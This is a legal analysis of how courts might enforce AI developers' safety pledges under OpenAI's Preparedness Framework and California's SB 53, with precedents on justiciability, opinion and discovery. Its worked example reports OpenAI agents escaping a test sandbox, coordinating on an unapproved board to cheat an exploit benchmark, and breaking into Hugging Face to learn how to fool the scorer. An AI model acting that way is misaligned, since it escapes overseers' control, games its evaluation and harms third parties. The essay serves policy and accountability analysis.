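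In a contract claim, much would depend on when the customer signed. Suppose a bank bought access to Codex in January 2026 under an agreement in which OpenAI promised to follow version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published what it meant by the clause in February, so the bank could not have known this when it signed and could rely on the ordinary meaning of the text. If the bank had instead signed in March after reading the system card, it would have known OpenAI's meaning, and that meaning would probably prevail unless the bank had objected or told OpenAI that it understood the clause differently.

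Good faith is not a defence to breach of contract or to non-compliance under SB 53. The January bank would still have trouble getting much of a remedy, because it would have to prove that the missing safeguards caused it a loss, and those safeguards concern OpenAI's internal use of the model. Without an incident that affected the bank, it might recover only nominal damages. The Attorney General, by contrast, can seek a penalty under SB 53 without proving that anyone was harmed.

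## Worked example: OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold after the Hugging Face breach

The dispute over the Hugging Face breach is about whether facts that OpenAI has largely published meet its own definition of Critical cyber capability, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read a table. If the facts meet that definition, one of OpenAI's models reached Critical in July 2026, and OpenAI had committed to halting development at that level.

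### The breach and OpenAI's response

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents (copies of a model that use tools and act over many steps) escaped from their isolated environment onto the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

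OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work for METR at OpenAI's premises. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

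Several outside experts thought the models may have reached Critical (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Nathan Calvin of Encode said the research model appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the models would meet the definition on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but its spokesperson promised a thorough review and a technical report.

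A week after its first announcement, OpenAI said it would take the results of its review to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "under our Preparedness Framework". Its technical report, published on 26 August, contains no finding on whether the research model was Critical. OpenAI has said that it assessed Sol as High, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. This means it had not designated the research model Critical by then, but not that it had considered the question and decided the model fell short. If the Safety Advisory Group never decided, a court would have no judgement to defer to.

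### Which model the claim would be about

The case that the research model reached Critical is much stronger than the case that Sol did. Agents running on the research model worked out the main attack and led it. Agents running on Sol reproduced one technique that others had already found and copied some private data. A claim that Sol reached Critical would probably fail on this evidence.

A court would probably find that OpenAI's framework covered the research model. OpenAI could argue that it did not, because only a few employees used the model and nobody planned to sell it. But the framework covers agents "deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier, and in July OpenAI described the research model as "even more capable" than Sol, which it had just released. Section 4.4 of the framework also covers models that reach Critical, whether or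 not OpenAI deploys them externally.

OpenAI's better argument is that the definition is about what "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents carried out this attack together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that sharing discoveries amplified the agents' abilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone.

The claimant would reply that a criminal with access to the model could also run hundreds of copies. OpenAI's method supports her, because its framework calls for tests that approximate "the full capability that the adversary" could extract, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and use tools). That standard also answers the objection that OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can use. The agents' cooperation should therefore count as something the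 model could do.

### The definition in parts

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's framework joins them with a capitalised "OR", so a claimant who fails on the first can still win on the second. The first four rows of the table come from the first condition and the last three from the second.

| OpenAI's words | Kind of term | Evidence from the breach | Likely finding |
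|---|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Borrowed, from computer security | OpenAI reports working attacks on several previously unknown flaws | Zero-days proved, range of severity arguable |
| "many" | Evaluative | The unknown flaws were in a few systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Not proved by the breach alone |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Borrowed, except that "critical" is evaluative | OpenAI says agents can attack "hardened production environments" | "Hardened" probably proved, "critical" arguable |
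| "without human intervention" | Evaluative in borderline cases | OpenAI says no human directed the actions, and METR describes agents coordinating among themselves | Proved |
| "novel strategies" | Evaluative | OpenAI refers to "novel attack paths" and an "unprecedented" incident | Probably proved |
| "hardened targets" | Borrowed | The same statement by OpenAI, although agents also used login credentials that people had left exposed | Probably proved |
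| "only a high level desired goal" | Evaluative | Agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, but OpenAI's report omits its prompt | Probably proved, depending on the prompt |

Johnston told Nolan that the phrase "all severity levels" might let OpenAI argue that the threshold had not been met. He suggested that a model might have to demonstrate an especially severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Agents did gain that kind of control over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but they used a publicly known flaw rather than a zero-day.

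The phrase could mean that a model must produce exploits at every grade of severity, or that it must be able to exploit even the most serious flaws. The second reading is more sensible, because a model that can exploit the most serious flaws can almost certainly exploit trivial ones. Security experts could grade the flaws used in the breach, and at least some would probably rank high, since they let agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

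"Critical systems" could mean systems that society depends on, such as power grids, or systems that matter a great deal to their owner. OpenAI's description of the associated risk refers to attacks on "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". The agents compromised OpenAI infrastructure, so the claimant has a good argument that the breach involved critical systems. She would have more difficulty proving "many", because a few systems at two companies are not many in ordinary English, and the breach does not show how many others the model could have broken into.

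The second condition fits the facts better. The framework's examples of novel operations include "those involving novel zero-days", and the agents used several. In response, OpenAI would quote its later remark that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Its expert could add that human attackers have long combined exposed passwords with unknown flaws. A court would probably give more weight to the framework's examples, because OpenAI put them beside the definition to explain the risk.

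OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, because exposed passwords make even a well-defended system less secure. But OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and it had outside security specialists check its key findings. It could say that it used "hardened" loosely, though a judge would wonder why it chose a word from its own threshold.

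The goal is the least certain element because OpenAI left out the specific prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI has said only that the test asks models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI could say that the agents had more than a high-level goal if the prompt set out detailed steps, but if it only told them to solve the task, they devised the attack on Hugging Face themselves.

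METR and Redwood Research's findings support the claimant here. Forlini reports that the agents could already produce the test's answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Nobody had given them that objective, and it was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

There is roughly a 65% chance that a court would find that the research model met the second condition. With only the breach as evidence, the claimant would probably fail on the first condition.

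### Why the breach might show only High capability

OpenAI's strongest defence is that its High threshold already covers much of what happened, including automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and automated exploitation of vulnerabilities. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, which OpenAI wrote while preparing for its first High models, describes High as including models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits. A zero-day attack therefore does not by itself prove that a model is Critical.

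Unlike the High threshold, the second condition for Critical requires a novel strategy and omits "reasonably" before "hardened". OpenAI also generally defines Critical capabilities as those that present a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The claimant would point out that OpenAI called the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

OpenAI would reply that the general definition is about threats of *severe* harm, and that the breach caused far less than that. The threshold is about what a model can do, so the claimant does not have to prove that a catastrophe happened. But a judge might reasonably doubt that breaking into one AI company shows an ability to cause a catastrophe. That doubt is the main reason the estimate is not higher than 65%.

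### What the halt clause requires

If the model was Critical, the court would have to decide what OpenAI promised to do about it. The framework contains two relevant commitments:

- In the table of thresholds, OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".
- In sections 1 and 4.2, it says that models that reach Critical require safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development. Section 4.4 similarly requires additional safeguards for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

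Specifying a safeguard means saying what it must be, which is less than putting it in place. OpenAI used a stronger verb for High models, which "require" security controls meeting the High standard. The cybersecurity row also has the word "standards" after "security controls", unlike the matching rows for biology and self-improvement. The extra word is probably a slip, but OpenAI could cite it to argue that the halt ends once it has written the standards.

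That reading of the halt clause is probably correct, but OpenAI would still be bound by its commitment in section 4.2. Suppose OpenAI decides on Monday that a Critical model may train only on machines with no route to the internet, and that it needs a month to build them. The halt clause alone would let it resume training on Tuesday, but section 4.2 would allow that only if other safeguards already reduced the risk enough. In most cases, then, OpenAI would have to wait until its safeguards were working, even though the halt clause requires only that they be specified.

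The two commitments differ in how much discretion they leave OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, so OpenAI could defend a decision under section 4.2 as a reasonable judgement. Whether it has specified any safeguards is a simpler question, and a dated document could settle it. The framework itself would not be enough, because its appendix sets out only a High standard. OpenAI did not promise to publish a Critical standard, so an internal one might be enough. If OpenAI had no Critical standard in July, the halt clause applied from the day the model reached Critical.

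"Further development" is also unclear, because OpenAI does not say which models it covers. It could mean all of OpenAI's models, but a court would more likely apply the halt to a particular model and others built from it, because the threshold is about a particular model's abilities.

### What OpenAI knew before the breach

The halt clause might add little to a claim about the research model. OpenAI reported shutting down work with the model's family by 23 July, apart from one version it found later. On 25 July, five days after connecting the breach to its own agents, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. A court might excuse the delay if OpenAI was working out which systems to stop.

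The commitment to have safeguards during development is a greater problem for OpenAI. Its safeguards did not contain the agents, so they were too weak for this model. OpenAI would say that it learned how capable the model was only from the breach. A court might read the commitment as applying only once OpenAI knew, or competent testing would have shown, that a model was Critical. In that case, earlier warnings would be important evidence.

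In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of unapproved internet access. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to take administrative control of a server inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July, rebuilt the server, tightened access to it and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

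OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communications. That may explain the decision to restart, but courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. A claimant could argue that by 6 July OpenAI had enough evidence to forecast that the model would reach Critical, which would satisfy section 4.4. OpenAI would answer that one flaw in one server was consistent with High. The claimant has a reasonable argument, but she would need internal messages showing how staff interpreted the June attack.

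She would still have a claim if the court found that the model was only High. In February, OpenAI said that a High cybersecurity model needs safeguards against misalignment only if it also has long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model behind the breach clearly had that autonomy, and the fact that agents ran the attack for several days without human direction is strong evidence that he is right. OpenAI's remaining defence would be that these safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment", whereas only a few employees used the research model.

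### What the Astra decisions show

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence of how the company interprets its own threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue.

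On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while many others stayed paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical.

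OpenAI explained the designation partly in plainer language, writing that with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This summary omits the definition's "all severity levels" and "critical", and "without a person guiding each step" is easier to satisfy than the original "without human intervention". The summary did not replace the full definition, which OpenAI repeated later in the same post, but it suggests that OpenAI did not regard the omitted words as separate requirements.

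The evidence OpenAI cited is more useful to a claimant than the summary. Besides benchmark scores, OpenAI described new flaws that Astra had found in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and two more in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. None of these is a power grid or a weapons system, so OpenAI seems to count widely used software as a critical system. It also seems to infer an ability to attack "many" systems from tests on a few difficult ones.

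If so, OpenAI would have trouble demanding a long list of victims before accepting that the research model was Critical. It could reply that its experts tested Astra systematically and that the published results were only examples. OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol, not with the research model, so the comparison does not show how far the research model fell short, if it did. The Astra evidence raises the claimant's chances on the first condition to roughly even.

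The pauses are less clear evidence about the halt clause. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, even while it thought the model might be Critical. It could explain this in three ways:

- The duty to halt had not begun on 7 August, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model has reached the threshold.
- OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, so the duty had ended.
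- "Halt" allows a developer to stop only the work that lacks adequate safeguards.

The first two explanations fit the text. The third doesn't fit well, because "halt further development" most naturally means stopping all development. OpenAI's own conduct would do little to support the third explanation, since nobody outside the company had accepted it.

The same conduct gives a claimant better evidence of what must happen before work resumes. OpenAI kept Astra work paused until it had met the new controls, although the narrow reading of the halt clause required it only to write them down. It said the work on these controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the September post, it wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". Because OpenAI accepted an expensive restriction and described it as a requirement, it would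 struggle to argue later that the restriction was optional. It could still say that it went further than the framework required.

Journalists read the commitment similarly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a commitment to pause development while the company worked out further protections. Neither article determines what the clause means, but in a deception claim they would give some idea of how reasonable readers understood it.

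OpenAI may find it hardest to explain why it treated the two models differently. It took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out Critical after laboratory tests. It has published no such assessment of the research model, which had broken into another company's live systems. OpenAI had locked that model away by then, so it may have seen no practical need for a rating. A court reviewing its good faith would still ask whether anyone had proposed a rating and how OpenAI responded.

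### The definition since the breach

OpenAI did not change the definition when applying it to Astra. It stated the two conditions in essentially the framework's words on both 7 August and 1 September. By mid-November, OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewrite that Axios reported in August, which would not govern what OpenAI did in July anyway.

Which law the Attorney General uses matters more here than it did for GPT-5.3-Codex. By July, OpenAI's SB 53 document was the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no halt clause, so he would find it hard to seek an SB 53 penalty for a failure to halt. He could more easily argue, under the Unfair Competition Law, that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards it did not have for Critical models. He would need to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and it would help him that few consumers would notice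 the difference between "specified" safeguards and working ones.

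## Does technical difficulty put a pledge beyond the courts?

A developer facing either of the claims just described could object, with good reason, that judges should not be deciding what an AI model can do. The science is unsettled, as the wide spread in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Some tests need a version of the model without safeguards and a great deal of computing power, so only the developer can run them. Models and frameworks change within months, while almost five years passed between Motorola's demands to Microsoft and the appeal ruling on its licensing promise. And a judge with no scientific training may believe the expert who speaks more clearly. In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, Judge Lynch (2013) wrote for the federal Second Circuit that courts are "ill-equipped" to referee disputes among qualified scientists.

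Judges have long decided technical questions that a whole industry had left open. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still held the owner at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The pace of technical change matters mostly for remedies. A court judges the model as it was when the developer acted, under the framework in force at that time. If the developer has since retired the model, an order to make it safer may be pointless, but the court can still impose a penalty or award damages.

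The objection also combines four different outcomes, which leave the developer in very different positions:

| Outcome | What the judge does | What the developer still faces |
|---|---|---|
| The court may not decide (nonjusticiability) | Dismisses the claim without weighing the evidence | Only pressure from outside the courts |
| The promise is too vague | Tries to interpret the words and finds no way to identify a breach | Claims on its clearer commitments and, under SB 53, a complaint that its framework explains too little |
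| The court decides but defers | Asks whether the developer's judgement was honest and rational | Disclosure of its records, and liability if the judgement fails that test |
| The claimant cannot prove the facts | Interprets the term and finds the evidence too weak | Claims about other models, on better evidence |

A developer would much prefer a ruling that the claim is nonjusticiable, because the case would end before it had to hand over any documents. But disagreement among experts is normally a reason for a court to defer or to find that the claimant has not proved her case. For the claim to be nonjusticiable, there must be a rule that prevents courts from deciding it whatever the evidence, and the existing rules of that kind are mostly based on something other than technical difficulty.

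### Political questions and religious ones

A developer would most like to quote a phrase from *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Urban voters in Tennessee sued because the state had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, although its cities had grown. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear the case, and it listed the signs of a "political question" that courts must leave alone. One sign is "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards". OpenAI could argue that nobody has a manageable standard for "meaningful" assistance to a novice.

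However, the Court based the political question doctrine on the separation of powers, so the doctrine protects decisions that belong to Congress or the President. In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), Walter Nixon, a federal judge convicted of lying to a grand jury, argued that the Senate had not properly "tried" his impeachment because a committee had heard the witnesses. The Supreme Court refused to review the procedure, partly because the word "try" was too imprecise to give courts a manageable standard. But it also relied heavily on the Constitution's grant to the Senate of the "sole Power" to try impeachments, and the Constitution gives OpenAI no such power over the meaning of "High".

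The doctrine could still apply to an AI pledge if the dispute were really about a military decision. In *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2009), the federal Eleventh Circuit dismissed a suit over a contractor's truck that crashed in a convoy in Iraq, because the court could not judge the driving without judging the army's choices of route, speed and spacing. If the Department of War ordered a developer to switch off a safeguard during an operation, a claim about the missing safeguard might fail for the same reason, but a claim about the developer's consumer products would not.

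Courts also refuse to decide what religious terms mean. In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), a Presbyterian congregation in Georgia had split, and both factions claimed the church property. The Supreme Court allowed Georgia's courts to settle the dispute by reading deeds, charters and other documents in secular terms. But if a court could not interpret a religious concept in a deed without settling a religious controversy, it had to accept the church authorities' answer.

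The kosher food cases show that the reason for this rule is constitutional and has little to do with difficulty. New York defined "kosher" as prepared according to "orthodox Hebrew religious requirements". The Second Circuit's *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Weiss* (2002) describes how state inspectors seized meat labelled "soaked and salted" from a shop on Long Island. In 1987, a state laboratory found that the outside of a beef steak was not significantly saltier than the inside, and the state concluded that the shop had not salted it properly. Salt is easy to measure, but the state was enforcing Orthodox rules on a shop supervised by a rabbi from the Conservative branch of Judaism. The court struck down the definition because it entangled the state with religion and favoured one branch over others.

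Nothing in the Constitution stops a court from choosing between two schools of AI researchers, so this rule should not extend to safety frameworks. New York's response is more useful. In 2004, the state passed a law that does not define "kosher". It requires sellers to name whoever certifies their food and to answer practical questions, such as whether they use separate ovens and sinks for kosher and non-kosher food, and it lets inspectors check the answers. The Second Circuit upheld the law in *Commack Self-Service Kosher Meats, Inc. v. Hooker* (Droney, 2012). A legislature worried about technical thresholds could similarly require developers to state who ran each test, how long it lasted and whether the safeguards were off. A court could then find an answer false without deciding what "High" means.

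### General quality and specific promises

Education cases are closer to what a developer needs, because judges in them have declined to intervene partly for practical reasons. Kevin Ross, the plaintiff in the Seventh Circuit case *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992), attended Creighton on a basketball scholarship, although his test scores were far below those of its average student. He alleged that the university had promised him enough tutoring to receive "a meaningful education". He left after four years with 96 of the 128 credits he needed and the reading skills of a seventh grader.

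The Seventh Circuit predicted that Illinois would not let Ross sue for "educational malpractice". It reasoned that there is no agreed standard for good teaching, that a student's failure can have many causes, that many lawsuits might follow, and that judges would end up supervising schools. It also refused to let students present the same complaint as a breach of contract. But Ross had also alleged that Creighton promised him specific services, withheld them and so shut him out of its academic programme. The court let that claim proceed because judges could decide it without second-guessing the faculty's professional judgement. Creighton then settled for $30,000 without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jurisprudence* (1992), so no court decided whether it had broken its promise.

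California courts, whose decisions the Seventh Circuit cited on both points, make a similar distinction. They rejected a claim of educational malpractice in *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), but in *Zumbrun v. University of Southern California* (1972) they let a student sue in contract after a professor stopped lecturing, gave no final exam and awarded everyone a B. The student must prove a specific promise. In an unpublished opinion, Judge Larkin of the Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected a claim by two master's students because they had too little evidence of such a promise.

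*Ross* is the decision most likely to influence AI cases. A claimant who alleged only that OpenAI's safety research was poor would be asking the court to grade scientific work in a field with few agreed standards, and it might well refuse. A claimant who alleged that OpenAI released a High model without writing a Safeguards Report would be in the same position as the student whose professor stopped lecturing. A claim based on the phrase "sufficiently minimize" would fall between these two. OpenAI promises a certain quality of result, but a court can at least check that result against the company's own efficacy thresholds.

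The Seventh Circuit's reasons are also weaker for AI companies than for universities. A developer has no academic freedom to protect when it decides whether to ship a product. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a large number of lawsuits is unlikely. He also does not have to prove what caused an injury. The concern about supervision still applies if he asks for an injunction, because a judge who ordered OpenAI to keep "adequate" safeguards might spend years approving changes to its training runs.

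California courts have a separate power to decline relief under the Unfair Competition Law, on which the state's suit against OpenAI partly rests. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a patient claimed that a group of nursing homes provided fewer hours of nursing than the law required. The Court of Appeal agreed that the trial judge could abstain, because working out the required hours for each home would have made the court a health-care regulator, a role a state department already had. OpenAI could cite this case, but no California agency is responsible for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Abstention therefore seems unlikely in a claim for penalties, though it is more plausible if the state asks the court to redesign OpenAI's safety programme.

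In an SB 53 case, the Attorney General can also argue that frameworks consist largely of technical thresholds, so if a court refused to interpret those thresholds, the act's duty to comply with a framework would cover almost nothing.

### Contested science and honest opinion

Developers have a better defence against a claim that they made a false statement. ONY and Chiesi sell competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi paid for a database comparing the drugs and hired doctors to present the findings. In 2011, the doctors reported in a leading journal that babies given ONY's drug were 49.6% more likely to die than babies given Chiesi's. ONY sued for false advertising and for deceptive practices under section 349 of New York's General Business Law. It argued that the doctors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the babies given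 Chiesi's drug were healthier to begin with.

Lynch upheld the dismissal of the case before ONY could see any of the other side's documents. He accepted that scientific conclusions are in principle matters of verifiable fact, but held that the law should treat them much like opinions if three conditions hold:

- the data are not fraudulent;
- the authors describe their data and methods accurately;
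- scientists genuinely disagree about the subject.

It helped that the article disclosed who paid for the study and suggested that higher doses of Chiesi's drug might explain the result. Chiesi could also promote the article's findings, because ONY did not claim that Chiesi had misstated them.

The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* criticised the decision for muddling an already unclear line between fact and opinion. Tushnet (2013), in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act*, said it was unclear whether later courts would limit the ruling to claims made to specialised audiences. The federal Fifth Circuit moved towards such a limit in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014). PlastiPure had told potential customers in a sales brochure that Eastman's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. Scientists disagreed about this too,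 but the court upheld a jury's verdict for Eastman because scientific disagreement about a subject does not make a company's advertisements about it immune.

The statement "our model does not reach the threshold" could fall on either side of that line. If a developer makes it in a technical report that sets out the tests, the results and their weaknesses, other researchers can judge the conclusion, and a federal court in New York would probably protect it. If the developer makes the same statement in a brochure for hospitals, *Eastman* is the better guide. Most system cards fall between the two. Developers write them partly for researchers but publish them alongside a product, without peer review and often without details a researcher would need. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI disclosed that its tests for autonomy were weak, which helps it under *ONY*, but the card gave no threshold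 score, so outsiders could not properly check its conclusion.

A developer can also argue that its statement was only an honest opinion. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers. Justice Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew. Investors would expect a company that calls its conduct lawful to have made a meaningful legal inquiry, and not to have ignored contrary advice from its own lawyers.

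Suppose a developer tells investors: "We believe, based on a study of 40 novices, that our model does not reach the High threshold for biology." The result depends on what the claimant can prove:

| What the claimant proves | Likely result under *Omnicare* |
|---|---|
| The model did reach the threshold, but the developer had looked carefully and honestly thought otherwise | No liability |
| The model reached the threshold, and the executives who approved the sentence knew it | False, because they did not hold the belief they stated |
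| The study had only 12 novices | False, because the sentence includes a fact that was wrong |
| The developer left out a second, larger study in which the model helped novices far more | Probably misleading, because investors would expect the opinion to fit what the developer knew |
| One junior scientist disagreed and six senior colleagues did not | Not misleading, because people expect some disagreement behind an opinion |

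The developer takes a greater risk if it drops the words "we believe". In Kagan's example, a chief executive who says flatly that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market has made a false statement if a competitor's are better, even if she did not know it. A developer would reply that everyone knows a threshold finding involves judgement. That reply is good if the dispute is about whether help to novices was "meaningful", but weaker if it is about whether the model could break into a particular kind of system.

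Two other points in *Omnicare* count against developers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a specific opinion suggests a more thorough investigation than a general one, and that omitting facts is more likely to mislead when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. A developer that ran the only tests has such knowledge. Omnicare had objected that inquiring into the basis for an opinion would be "hopelessly amorphous". Kagan answered that courts had been doing so for decades in misrepresentation cases. That is also a fair answer to the claim that threshold statements are unmanageable.

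*Omnicare* interpreted a strict-liability rule for the documents companies file when they offer shares to the public. The Ninth Circuit extended *Omnicare*'s approach to ordinary securities fraud in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017), although investors in those cases must also prove intent or recklessness. A California court could borrow the approach to decide whether a statement was "reasonable under the circumstances" for SB 53's exemption.

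Neither *ONY* nor *Omnicare* protects false statements of plain fact, such as those SolarWinds allegedly made about its passwords. The decisions also do not help a developer accused of breaking the commitment itself, because an honest opinion does not excuse a failure to put the promised safeguards in place.

### Getting the test results

Proof is a more serious obstacle than interpretation because the developer usually holds nearly all the evidence. Kierans and colleagues say this opacity makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability after harm occurs.

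The problem is worst at the start of a private lawsuit. Under *Omnicare*, an investor must identify particular facts that the company left out, which the Court called "no small task". In federal securities cases, she normally cannot demand documents until the judge rules that her complaint is strong enough to proceed. The investor in the example would therefore need to learn about the second study before she could ask for it. California's Attorney General is in a better position because he can subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue, as he did with OpenAI.

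Once discovery begins, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. The federal rules allow a party to test or sample electronic material, not just read it, so a claimant could ask to run her own experiments on the model. In copyright litigation in New York, OpenAI let newspapers' experts search its training data under controlled conditions, and the court later ordered it to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

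Trade secret protection limits this access but does not end it. In California, the owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people injured after a tyre failed wanted the formula for its rubber. The Court of Appeal held that they first had to show, in some detail, why they needed the formula to prove their case, and that they had not done so. A claimant could easily show that she needs a model's scores on a hacking test to prove that it reached a hacking threshold. She would seldom need a copy of the weights, because her expert could send prompts to the model on the developer's own machines.

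Some test results are dangerous to disclose, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen. A judge can limit such material to approved experts in a secure room and keep it out of the public record. Classified evidence is harder to handle. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, and the builders said they were late because the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing state secrets, so the Supreme Court gave neither side a remedy. A dispute over a model that a government agency had tested in secret could end the same way. Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so a developer could not invoke it merely because its research was sensitive.

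SB 53 reduces the imbalance in evidence but does not remove it. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it can, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General would therefore know what to request, and the developer could not justify having discarded it during that period.

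The act does not require an outside audit. Kierans and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where software makers must keep records tracing each safety requirement through development, and regulators can audit those records. An AI evaluator usually sees what the developer agrees to show it, as METR did with Sol.

Whistleblowers may fill more of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. A single evaluator who knew about the second study could tell the Attorney General, who could then subpoena it. But the act protects only these employees, so a contractor who ran the same study might have to rely on other laws.

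### Opacity the developer created

It seems unfair that a developer could benefit from not collecting evidence. Contra proferentem cannot make up for missing evidence, but courts have rules for it, which depend on why the evidence is missing.

Keeping a trade secret is lawful, so a court should not hold secrecy against a developer that gives its results to the claimant's expert under a protective order. If the developer offers weak evidence when it could have produced better, the court should view the weak evidence with distrust under section 412 of California's Evidence Code. This would apply to OpenAI if it relied on a one-page summary of a test and did not produce the full results. Destroying evidence is more serious, but a federal court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

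The hardest situation is one in which the developer never ran a test it had promised. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) offers a solution. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none, and the motel had done neither. Nobody saw the drownings, so the family could not prove that a lifeguard would have prevented them. The California Supreme Court put the burden on the motel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

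Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing every model for autonomy before wide internal use. It skips the test for one model, uses the model for three months and then deletes it. The Attorney General can prove that the developer skipped the test but can no longer prove that the model was autonomous and needed further safeguards. By analogy with *Haft*, the court should make the developer prove that the model was not autonomous. Otherwise a developer that skipped the test would be better off than one that ran it and got a worrying result. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a similar weakness in Japan before the Fukushima disaster, when the governance of the nuclear industry encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

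The analogy is imperfect because *Haft* was a claim for compensation by a bereaved family, and a court may be less willing to reverse the burden of proof when the state is seeking a penalty. Reversing the burden might also lead developers to promise fewer tests, although SB 53 limits this by requiring their frameworks to explain how they assess catastrophic risk. A California court would probably reverse the burden only if the developer had broken a clear duty to test or keep records and the evidence was missing because of that breach. If the developer had promised no such test, the claimant would have to prove the model's abilities in the ordinary way.
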